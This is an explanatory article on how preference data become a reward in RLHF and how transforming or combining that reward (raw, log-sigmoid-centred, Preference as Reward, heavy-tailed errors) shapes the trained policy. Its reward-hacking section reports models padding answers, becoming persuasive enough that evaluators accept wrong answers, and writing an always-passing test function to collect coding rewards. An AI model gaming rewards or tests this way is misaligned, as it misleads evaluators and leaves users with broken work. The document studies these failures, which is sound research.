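# Transforming and Combining Rewards When Language Models Are Trained on Preference Data

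## How comparisons become a reward and the reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tone. Developers start from a model that can already predict text and follow instructions. They collect comparisons between responses, use them to fit a second model that gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

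Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates what such training adds. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on it, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. RLHF is responsible for only part of that change. The textbook's September 2026 edition describes RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly affects style and qualities that no program can check.

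The language model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *base policy* $\pi_0$ is the model before reward training begins.

### From ranked responses to a number

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the method that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and that later work took as its template. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. The team gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts. To build the *reward model*, they took a language model, removed the final layer that picks the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

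The link between that number and the rankings is the *Bradley-Terry model*, an assumption about how preferences arise. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred in 73% of judgements, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 99.3% for a gap of 5. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) mentions one way to motivate the formula, which is to suppose that a judge perceives each response's reward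 with some random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, this gives exactly the sigmoid.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and about 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training therefore raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's mainly in pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

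The resulting reward model is a noisy measure of human preferences. The contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split these contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Their accuracy on the unseen group was close to the rate of agreement between contractors, but they still mispredicted about three comparisons in ten. These figures date from 2022 and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of a current reward model, although the formula and the loss have not changed.

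The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, not on their absolute level. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged. More generally, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any quantity that depends only on the prompt, gives an identical fit to the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization*, in which the factor $e^{C(x)}$ multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the Bradley-Terry fraction and cancels.

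A score of 3 on a question about cooking and a score of 3 on a question about tax need not mean the same thing, because the comparisons never linked the two scales. Any offset between them is an arbitrary result of training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by the contractors scored zero on average. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset, but the offset $C(x)$ can still vary from prompt to prompt.

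### From the number to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as high as possible. Done without restraint, this would collapse the policy onto whichever response the reward model happened to rate highest. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. For each prompt they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

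The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. Here $u$ is the reward used in training, which may be the *raw reward* $r$ from the reward model or a *transformed reward*, meaning a function of $r$. The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. A smaller weight $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in what the model writes. Textbooks such as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teach this objective as the standard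 one.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Multiplying each response's probability under the base policy by $\exp(u/\beta)$ and dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, gives new probabilities that add up to 1.

We can write both terms as one average, the mean of $u - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the mean of $\log(\pi/\pi_0) - u/\beta$. Moving $u/\beta$ inside the logarithm multiplies $\pi_0$ by $\exp(u/\beta)$, and dividing this product by $Z(x)$ makes it a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, the optimal policy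 is $\pi = \pi^*$.

The solution describes an ideal end point that a real network with a finite training run only approaches. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem by rearranging the solution to express the reward through the policy, so that $Z(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. It therefore has no step between the reward model and the policy update, where a reward would otherwise be reshaped.

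$C(x)$ also drops out of the solution, as long as training uses the raw reward. It multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels this factor.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the base policy gives each a probability of one third. At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each multiplier by that sum gives the first row of the table.

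| Rewards used for A, B, C | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Doubling the rewards doesn't change the ranking, with C still above B and B above A. But it does change the trained policy, which now produces C 87% of the time and almost never produces A.

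But doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, as the second and third rows show, because the solution depends only on the ratio $u/\beta$. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the solution. So with a single reward, any straight-line transformation $u = ar + b$, with a fixed positive $a$, has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$.

The last row applies a non-linear transformation that keeps the order of the three responses but shrinks the step from B to C to a tenth of the step from A to B. Under the raw rewards, the two steps are the same size, so the ratio of C's probability to B's equals the ratio of B's to A's for every value of $\beta$. In the last row, those ratios are about 1.1 and 2.7, so no value of $\beta$ reproduces that policy with the raw rewards. A non-linear transformation therefore changes which improvements the training rewards. Under this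 objective, this is the only way reshaping a single reward can have an effect that changing $\beta$ cannot.

Transforming the reward makes the offset $C(x)$ matter again. Suppose two responses have raw rewards of 0 and 2, and the training signal is the sigmoid of the reward. The transformed rewards are 0.50 and 0.88, a gap of 0.38. If the reward model adds an offset of 5 on this prompt, which the comparison data can neither detect nor rule out, the raw rewards become 5 and 7 and the transformed rewards become 0.993 and 0.999. The gap shrinks to 0.006, so training barely favours the better response even though the preferences are the same. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out this problem and fix it by subtracting a *reference reward*, the score of a chosen comparison response to the same prompt, before applying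 their own transformation (the logarithm of the sigmoid). Any offset is in both scores and cancels out, but someone has to choose the comparison response.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-k

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the policy that training should produce. To reach it, an algorithm samples responses, scores them and slightly adjusts the policy, many thousands of times.

For InstructGPT that algorithm was PPO, or proximal policy optimization. The policy writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty at each token. A second network, the *critic*, predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. The update makes tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO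 also limits how far each update can go. It tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of each choice and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains.

The critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is usually a network about as large as the policy. Its task is also hard, since it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward model normally scores only the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO draws several responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and uses their average reward as the expected score. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. This fits the way reward models learn, from comparisons within a prompt. Subtracting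 the group's average also removes $C(x)$ from a raw reward, but it can't undo the effect of a curved transformation applied beforehand, because by then the offset has already compressed the gaps between rewards.

GRPO was first used for mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use on a large general-purpose model, where it brought the model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores. Unlike the standard objective described above, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Doubling every reward therefore leaves its advantages unchanged, so the equivalence between doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ does not hold for GRPO as DeepSeek defined it. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) also shows that the policy GRPO converges to is generally not the exponential reweighting of the base policy.

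*Best-of-k* draws $k$ responses from the base policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. In the three-response example with $k = 2$, C is kept if at least one draw is C, which has probability $1 - (2/3)^2$, or about 0.56. B is kept with probability $1/3$. A is kept only if both draws are A, which has probability $1/9$.

No strictly increasing transformation can alter those numbers. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(r_1) > f(r_2)$ exactly when $r_1 > r_2$, so the response with the highest raw reward also has the highest transformed reward, and best-of-k selects the same one. Doubling the reward, taking its sigmoid and taking the logarithm of its sigmoid all give the same selection. A hard cap is not strictly increasing and can create ties, in which case the selection depends on the tie-breaking rule. Comparing two strictly increasing transformations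 of the same reward by best-of-k will show no difference, even if they would give different results in PPO.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

The reward is only a prediction of what people would prefer, learned from a limited set of comparisons. Training pushes the model toward outputs that score well, including those that score well only because the prediction is wrong. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

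A familiar problem in preference training is excess length. If judges tend to favour fuller answers, often for good reason, a reward model fitted to their choices can give credit for length itself, and a policy trained on that reward pads its answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) prints examples from dialogue models, including responses about Christmas customs and cactus care that are marked as overly verbose. Other examples in the paper are too cautious and refuse with a string of apologies. A worse problem is that training can make errors harder for the human judges themselves to catch. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports work in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often.

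The problem can also occur without human raters. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task in which the reward came from running tests, and a model could get the full reward by defining its own test function that always passed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 49.8% of responses under the training system prompt did this while giving an incorrect solution.

The solution to the KL-penalised objective shows why small mistakes in a reward can have large effects. If the reward model overrates a response by 2, then at $\beta = 1$ the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by $e^2$, about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 55. Raising $\beta$ dampens the errors, but it dampens the real signal in the same proportion, which is why there is interest in modifying the reward itself. Whether that helps depends on where the errors lie. But *Modularized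 Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component added to a reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit.

When there is more than one reward, the choice of function also affects the balance between them. Developers commonly want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and may train a reward model for each quality. Suppose that one response scores 0 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 for each, all measured relative to suitable reference responses. If the raw rewards are added, the first response ranks higher, with 5 against 4. If their sigmoids are added, the second does, with about 1.76 against 1.49. Even best-of-k then selects a different response, although the sigmoid doesn't change how either reward alone ranks the two. Doubling just one of the rewards also shifts the balance between them, and no setting of $\beta$ can shift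 it back.

Wang and colleagues treat two problems as closely related. The first is what function, if any, to apply to a learned reward before training a policy on it. The second is how to combine several rewards into the single number that training requires.

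## The case for using the learned reward unchanged

The simplest choice is to use the reward model's scores unchanged. Their scale is already meaningful, since the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. A developer who worries about reward hacking can limit how far training raises the score, or correct the reward model.

Using the raw reward also leaves the developer with one less decision. The reward's offset $C(x)$ cancels automatically, whereas a sigmoid or its logarithm needs a reference response for each prompt, and the choice of reference affects the result. Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. No stock reply was suitable for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the base policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference.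 Nothing in the preference data shows that the 85th percentile is a better choice than the 50th.

### Reproducing the proportions in the comparisons

A more ambitious argument concerns fidelity to what people chose. The Bradley-Terry model extends from pairs to whole sets of responses. In the extended version, called the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that people pick $y$ out of all the possible responses is

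$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the base policy gives every response the same probability, the trained policy $\pi^*$ from the previous section produces each response exactly as often as people would choose it.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. With a uniform base policy, the trained policy's odds of A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

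| β | Odds of A over B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

A smaller $\beta$ turns a modest majority into near unanimity. After a non-linear transformation, though, there may be no single value of $\beta$ that reproduces the proportions on every prompt. For example, if the transformation is the sigmoid of the reward, with B as the reference response, A and B score 0.6 and 0.5 on the 60/40 prompt, a gap of 0.1. On a second prompt, where people split 90/10, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, a gap of 0.4. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.247 restores the 60/40 split on the first prompt but gives 83.5/16.5 on the second. The raw reward gives both splits correctly at $\beta = 1$.

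Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain why matching the proportions of people's preferences might matter. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and it can't learn this from a model that always gives the majority's answer. They want the model to match these proportions only on prompts with no single correct answer. If 40% of raters pick the wrong answer to a tax question, the model shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time. Even on matters of taste, some of the disagreement in the data comes from careless rating.

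The argument also depends on a stronger KL penalty than developers may use. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the ideal solution turns a 60/40 split into 98/2, and at 0.01, B effectively vanishes. Training moves the model toward that solution, though a real run may stop well short of it.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

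The other condition, a uniform base policy, never holds for a language model. The trained policy's odds of A over B are the base policy's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. If the base policy produces B 99 times as often as A, and people prefer A 60/40, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained policy's odds of A over B are 1.5 to 99. It therefore picks A over B 1.5% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

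In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, the base policy gives one of two responses almost no probability, and the trained policy does the same, whatever people prefer. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the distortion comes from the base policy. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the base policy's influence but exaggerates people's preferences.

To see how common the problem is, they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base policy's relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences spread across the range. They suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. This makes the result hard to interpret as a loss of opinions. A policy can recommend tea in thousands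 of wordings, so we can't infer much about how often it recommends tea from the low probability of one long wording.

Their correction keeps the raw reward and changes the penalty. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The rearrangement that gave $\pi^*$ in the previous section also turns this objective into a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and the Plackett-Luce probabilities, so the objective is largest when the two agree. Xiao and colleagues also prove that $-\log \pi$ is the only regulariser of this kind that gives an exact match, apart from added terms that don't change the optimum. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the base policy does not remove the bias.

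The method produced unnatural text when applied directly. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text's tokens are under a model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 with this method and about 7 with standard training. The entropy term favours spreading probability over strings of tokens, almost all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the term to responses whose probability under the base policy exceeds a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

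With this version, the divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Zero would be a perfect match. Llama-2-7B's average response also more than doubled in length. Both models are now well out of date, and the experiment measured agreement with the reward model, not with people.

### Restraining training and repairing the reward model

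Exact proportions matter less to a developer who just wants a better assistant. The case for using the raw reward is then that reward hacking comes from optimising too far against a faulty reward model, and that the developer can fix both the over-optimisation and the faulty model directly, without transforming the reward.

One remedy is a stronger KL penalty. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the measured reward but improved the win rate. Another is early stopping, which means keeping a copy of the policy saved before its quality starts to fall. The raw reward curve didn't show when to stop, because the measured reward kept climbing while the win rate fell. Fu and colleagues could see the decline because they had a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the policy's responses every tenth of an epoch (one pass through the training data). Early stopping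 on a raw reward needs such an outside judge throughout the run. As Xiao and colleagues point out, early stopping also can't restore the proportions in the comparisons, since the policy is still moving toward a skewed target.

The remaining option is to repair the reward model so that the reward doesn't need a transformation to limit the effect of its errors. Fu and colleagues tested three repairs on Gemma2-2B with PPO. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one. ODIN trains two scoring heads, one of them to absorb the effect of length, and discards that head before policy training. The third repair penalizes large values during reward model training. After one epoch, the policy trained with WARM won 60.7% of length-adjusted comparisons against the model it started from. The policies trained with the other two repairs won none, and the one trained on the unrepaired reward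 won 0.1%. The test covered only one small model and one dataset, but it shows that a plausible repair can fail completely.

A repair made before training may also go out of date as the policy changes. For *rubric* rewards, which score a response against a list of criteria, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) refines the rubric before training so that it separates excellent responses from good ones more accurately. *CARE* (2026) continues the repair during training, because the policy's best-scoring responses keep shifting in ways that are hard to predict. CARE checks the top-scoring response for signs of exploiting the rubric, then amends a criterion or adds a new one to prevent the exploit.

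A rubric is easier to amend than a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose errors are somewhere in a network's weights. The closest equivalent to amending a rubric is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model, which costs more and takes longer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The main theoretical objection to this programme is that the KL penalty may not restrain the policy at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's real quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether the KL penalty protects quality depends on how often extreme errors occur.

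A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. Financial returns are a standard example, while the bell curve is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base policy have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any positive $\varepsilon$ there is a policy with average reward above $M$ and KL divergence from the base policy below $\varepsilon$.

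The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, and let $q$ be the probability that the base policy's response scores above it. Scale up all those responses by the same factor until together they have probability $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate. A share $c/t$ of responses now scores above $t$, so the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL cost is at most about

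$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks toward zero as $t$ increases. The table shows the cost at $c = 10$ for a heavy tail, $q = t^{-3}$, and a light one, $q = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
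| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 10 or more in every row. With the light tail, the KL divergence needed for this gain stays close to 10 however high the threshold is, but with the heavy tail it falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

The policy gets a higher reward without producing better responses. In the last row, it behaves like the base policy in all but one response in 100,000. A companion theorem shows that if real quality is light-tailed, its average returns to the base policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails, because a heavy-tailed reward makes the normalising sum $Z(x)$ infinite for every $\beta$.

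The theorem does not assume that errors are independent of quality. It does assume that rewards are unbounded, but a model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum. In practice, "heavy-tailed" can only mean that the rewards follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. In the last row of the table, the base policy would produce a response above the threshold about once in $10^{18}$ attempts, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would be unlikely ever to sample one. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence, which could still improve quality.

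They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing $\beta$ raises average quality without limit. This can fail without independence. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, those with $V$ between −1 and 1, where the errors follow a wider normal distribution. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for high scores can't raise average quality much above 1.

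### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, whereas the theorem describes a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence.

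These measurements are of the reward, since nobody can observe the error separately, but a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The results also don't explain why policies trained against small reward models get worse with too much optimisation, even though the rewards seem light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors and quality not being independent in practice.

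Later theory supports the emphasis on tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and distinguished useless from harmful over-optimisation. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error is independent of quality. When both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, selecting for ever higher measured reward still raises quality without limit. But in a heavy-tailed case they constructed, where large errors tend to accompany low quality, the same selection drives quality down to its minimum. Dependence can therefore make heavy tails worse than Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies, although this analysis models optimisation as selection above a rising threshold, without a KL penalty.

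Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They note that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tail heavy by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. A stronger reward model that was not used in training scored the results. Under the KL penalty, its scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model, while the training reward generally kept increasing. With the raw reward, there was no such clear split between the two. Since raising rewards to a power is a non-linear transformation, the experiment is as much evidence against stretching the top of the reward scale as it is against the KL penalty.

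A second experiment is less favorable to using the raw reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a 2025 reward model, and heavy-tailed rewards appeared without artificial stretching. Under the KL penalty, the training reward again rose while an outside score eventually fell. A reward that is well behaved on ordinary responses may not remain so after the policy learns to exploit its flaws.

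Using the *Rényi divergence* as the penalty instead of KL prevented the collapse in both experiments. It averages a power of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, so it penalizes making a rare response common much more than KL does. Zhang and colleagues prove that it keeps the gain in measured reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Developers could adopt this penalty and leave the reward unchanged, but they would lose the match with people's choice probabilities. At order 2, for example, the factor applied to a response's base probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially.

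Bounding the reward would also rule out a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that a bound can introduce its own error. A stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Most preference data resemble the Atari case more closely, because each label records which of two responses someone preferred but not by how much. Harmful responses are more like the trading case, because one very bad answer can outweigh many small improvements.

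## The case for a reward that levels off

The comparisons record which response people preferred but not by how much, so a Bradley-Terry reward measures only how consistently people prefer one response to another. People might choose a corrected letter over the same letter with a misspelt name in 99 comparisons out of 100, and they might choose a right answer over a wrong one just as often. The raw reward would then differ by about 4.6 in both pairs.

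Supporters of a reward that levels off argue that once a response is good, a higher score usually helps the user little and is more likely to reflect a reward model error. They conclude that training should concentrate on responses that are still poor. Wang and colleagues derive such a curve from a definition of training's goal. Fu and colleagues reach a similar curve by asking what keeps PPO stable.

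### Sampling responses that people would call good

Suppose a judge calls each response either good or not good, and write $G=1$ for good. Judges may disagree, so a response has a probability $p(G=1 \mid x,y)$ of being called good. Wang and colleagues want the trained policy to write what the base policy would write, given that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

$$\pi_0(y \mid x, G=1) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(G=1 \mid x,y)}{p(G=1 \mid x)}.$$

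The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt. To control how strongly training favours good responses, they raise the probability of goodness to a power:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $1/\beta$ is a whole number, the extra factor is the probability that $1/\beta$ independent judges would all call the response good. This means one judge when $\beta = 1$ and ten when $\beta = 0.1$.

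The KL-penalised objective has the solution $\pi^* \propto \pi_0 \exp(u/\beta)$. It matches the target if $\exp(u/\beta) = p(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$, which means

$$u(x,y) = \log p(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

The remaining step is to get this probability from the reward model. If raters had labelled single responses as good or bad, the reward model would have learned the log-odds of "good", and its sigmoid would be the probability. Comparisons give only differences between rewards, with an arbitrary offset $C(x)$ for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore define a good response as one that a judge would prefer to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that preference is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference reward. The training reward is then

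$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

They call this the *log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation*.

The paper's main example has two responses that beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999. Relative to the reference, their raw rewards are $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.60$ and $\log(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.91$. At $\beta = 1$, this gap of 2.31 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by $e^{2.31}$, or about 10. The LSC rewards are $\log 0.99$ and $\log 0.999$, so the factor is only $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, both factors are raised to the tenth power.

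| Training reward | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 10.1 | 11 billion |
| LSC | 1.01 | 1.09 |

Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell these two responses apart. If it can't, noise in the raw reward causes an enormous shift in the policy.

Comparing the two rewards at the same $\beta$ exaggerates the contrast a little. LSC shrinks the gaps between rewards, so Wang and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty with it to let the policy move as far from the base policy as it did with the raw reward. For helpfulness, they used $\beta$ values from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and about 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC. Even at 0.02, the LSC factor in this example is only about 1.6, while the raw factor at 0.09 is over 100 billion.

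### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues' first design principle is that the training reward should be bounded, because rewards with a large variance cause problems in PPO. The critic learns to predict future reward by minimising squared error, and high-variance rewards are hard to predict. A poor prediction gives a poor estimate of the advantage, and the policy then changes too much in one update.

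Their second principle is that it should rise rapidly at first and then gradually saturate. They regard low-scoring responses as relatively safe to improve and high-scoring ones as more open to reward hacking. The sigmoid satisfies both principles, provided that training begins on its steep part. They therefore subtract the reward of a response drawn from the base policy:

$$u(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

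The policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so the difference starts near zero on average, where the sigmoid is steepest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's response to the reference, which is why the method is called *Preference as Reward* (PAR). By default, Fu and colleagues draw ten reference responses per prompt and average the probabilities. The average estimates how often a judge would prefer the response to one from the base policy.

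They support the first principle with a theorem. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total future reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. With the value they used in PPO, 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. PAR adds one number between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, and the variance of such a number can't exceed 0.25. The KL penalties at each token add some variance, but the raw reward has no comparable limit.

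### Where the two curves differ

Let $p$ be the probability that a response beats the reference. The raw reward, measured from the reference, is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the LSC reward is $\log p$, and the PAR reward is $p$. The slope of each curve is the rate at which the training reward rises with the raw reward. It is always 1 for the raw reward, $1-p$ (the probability that the reference wins) for LSC, and $p(1-p)$ for PAR.

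| Raw reward minus reference | Probability of beating reference | LSC slope | PAR slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

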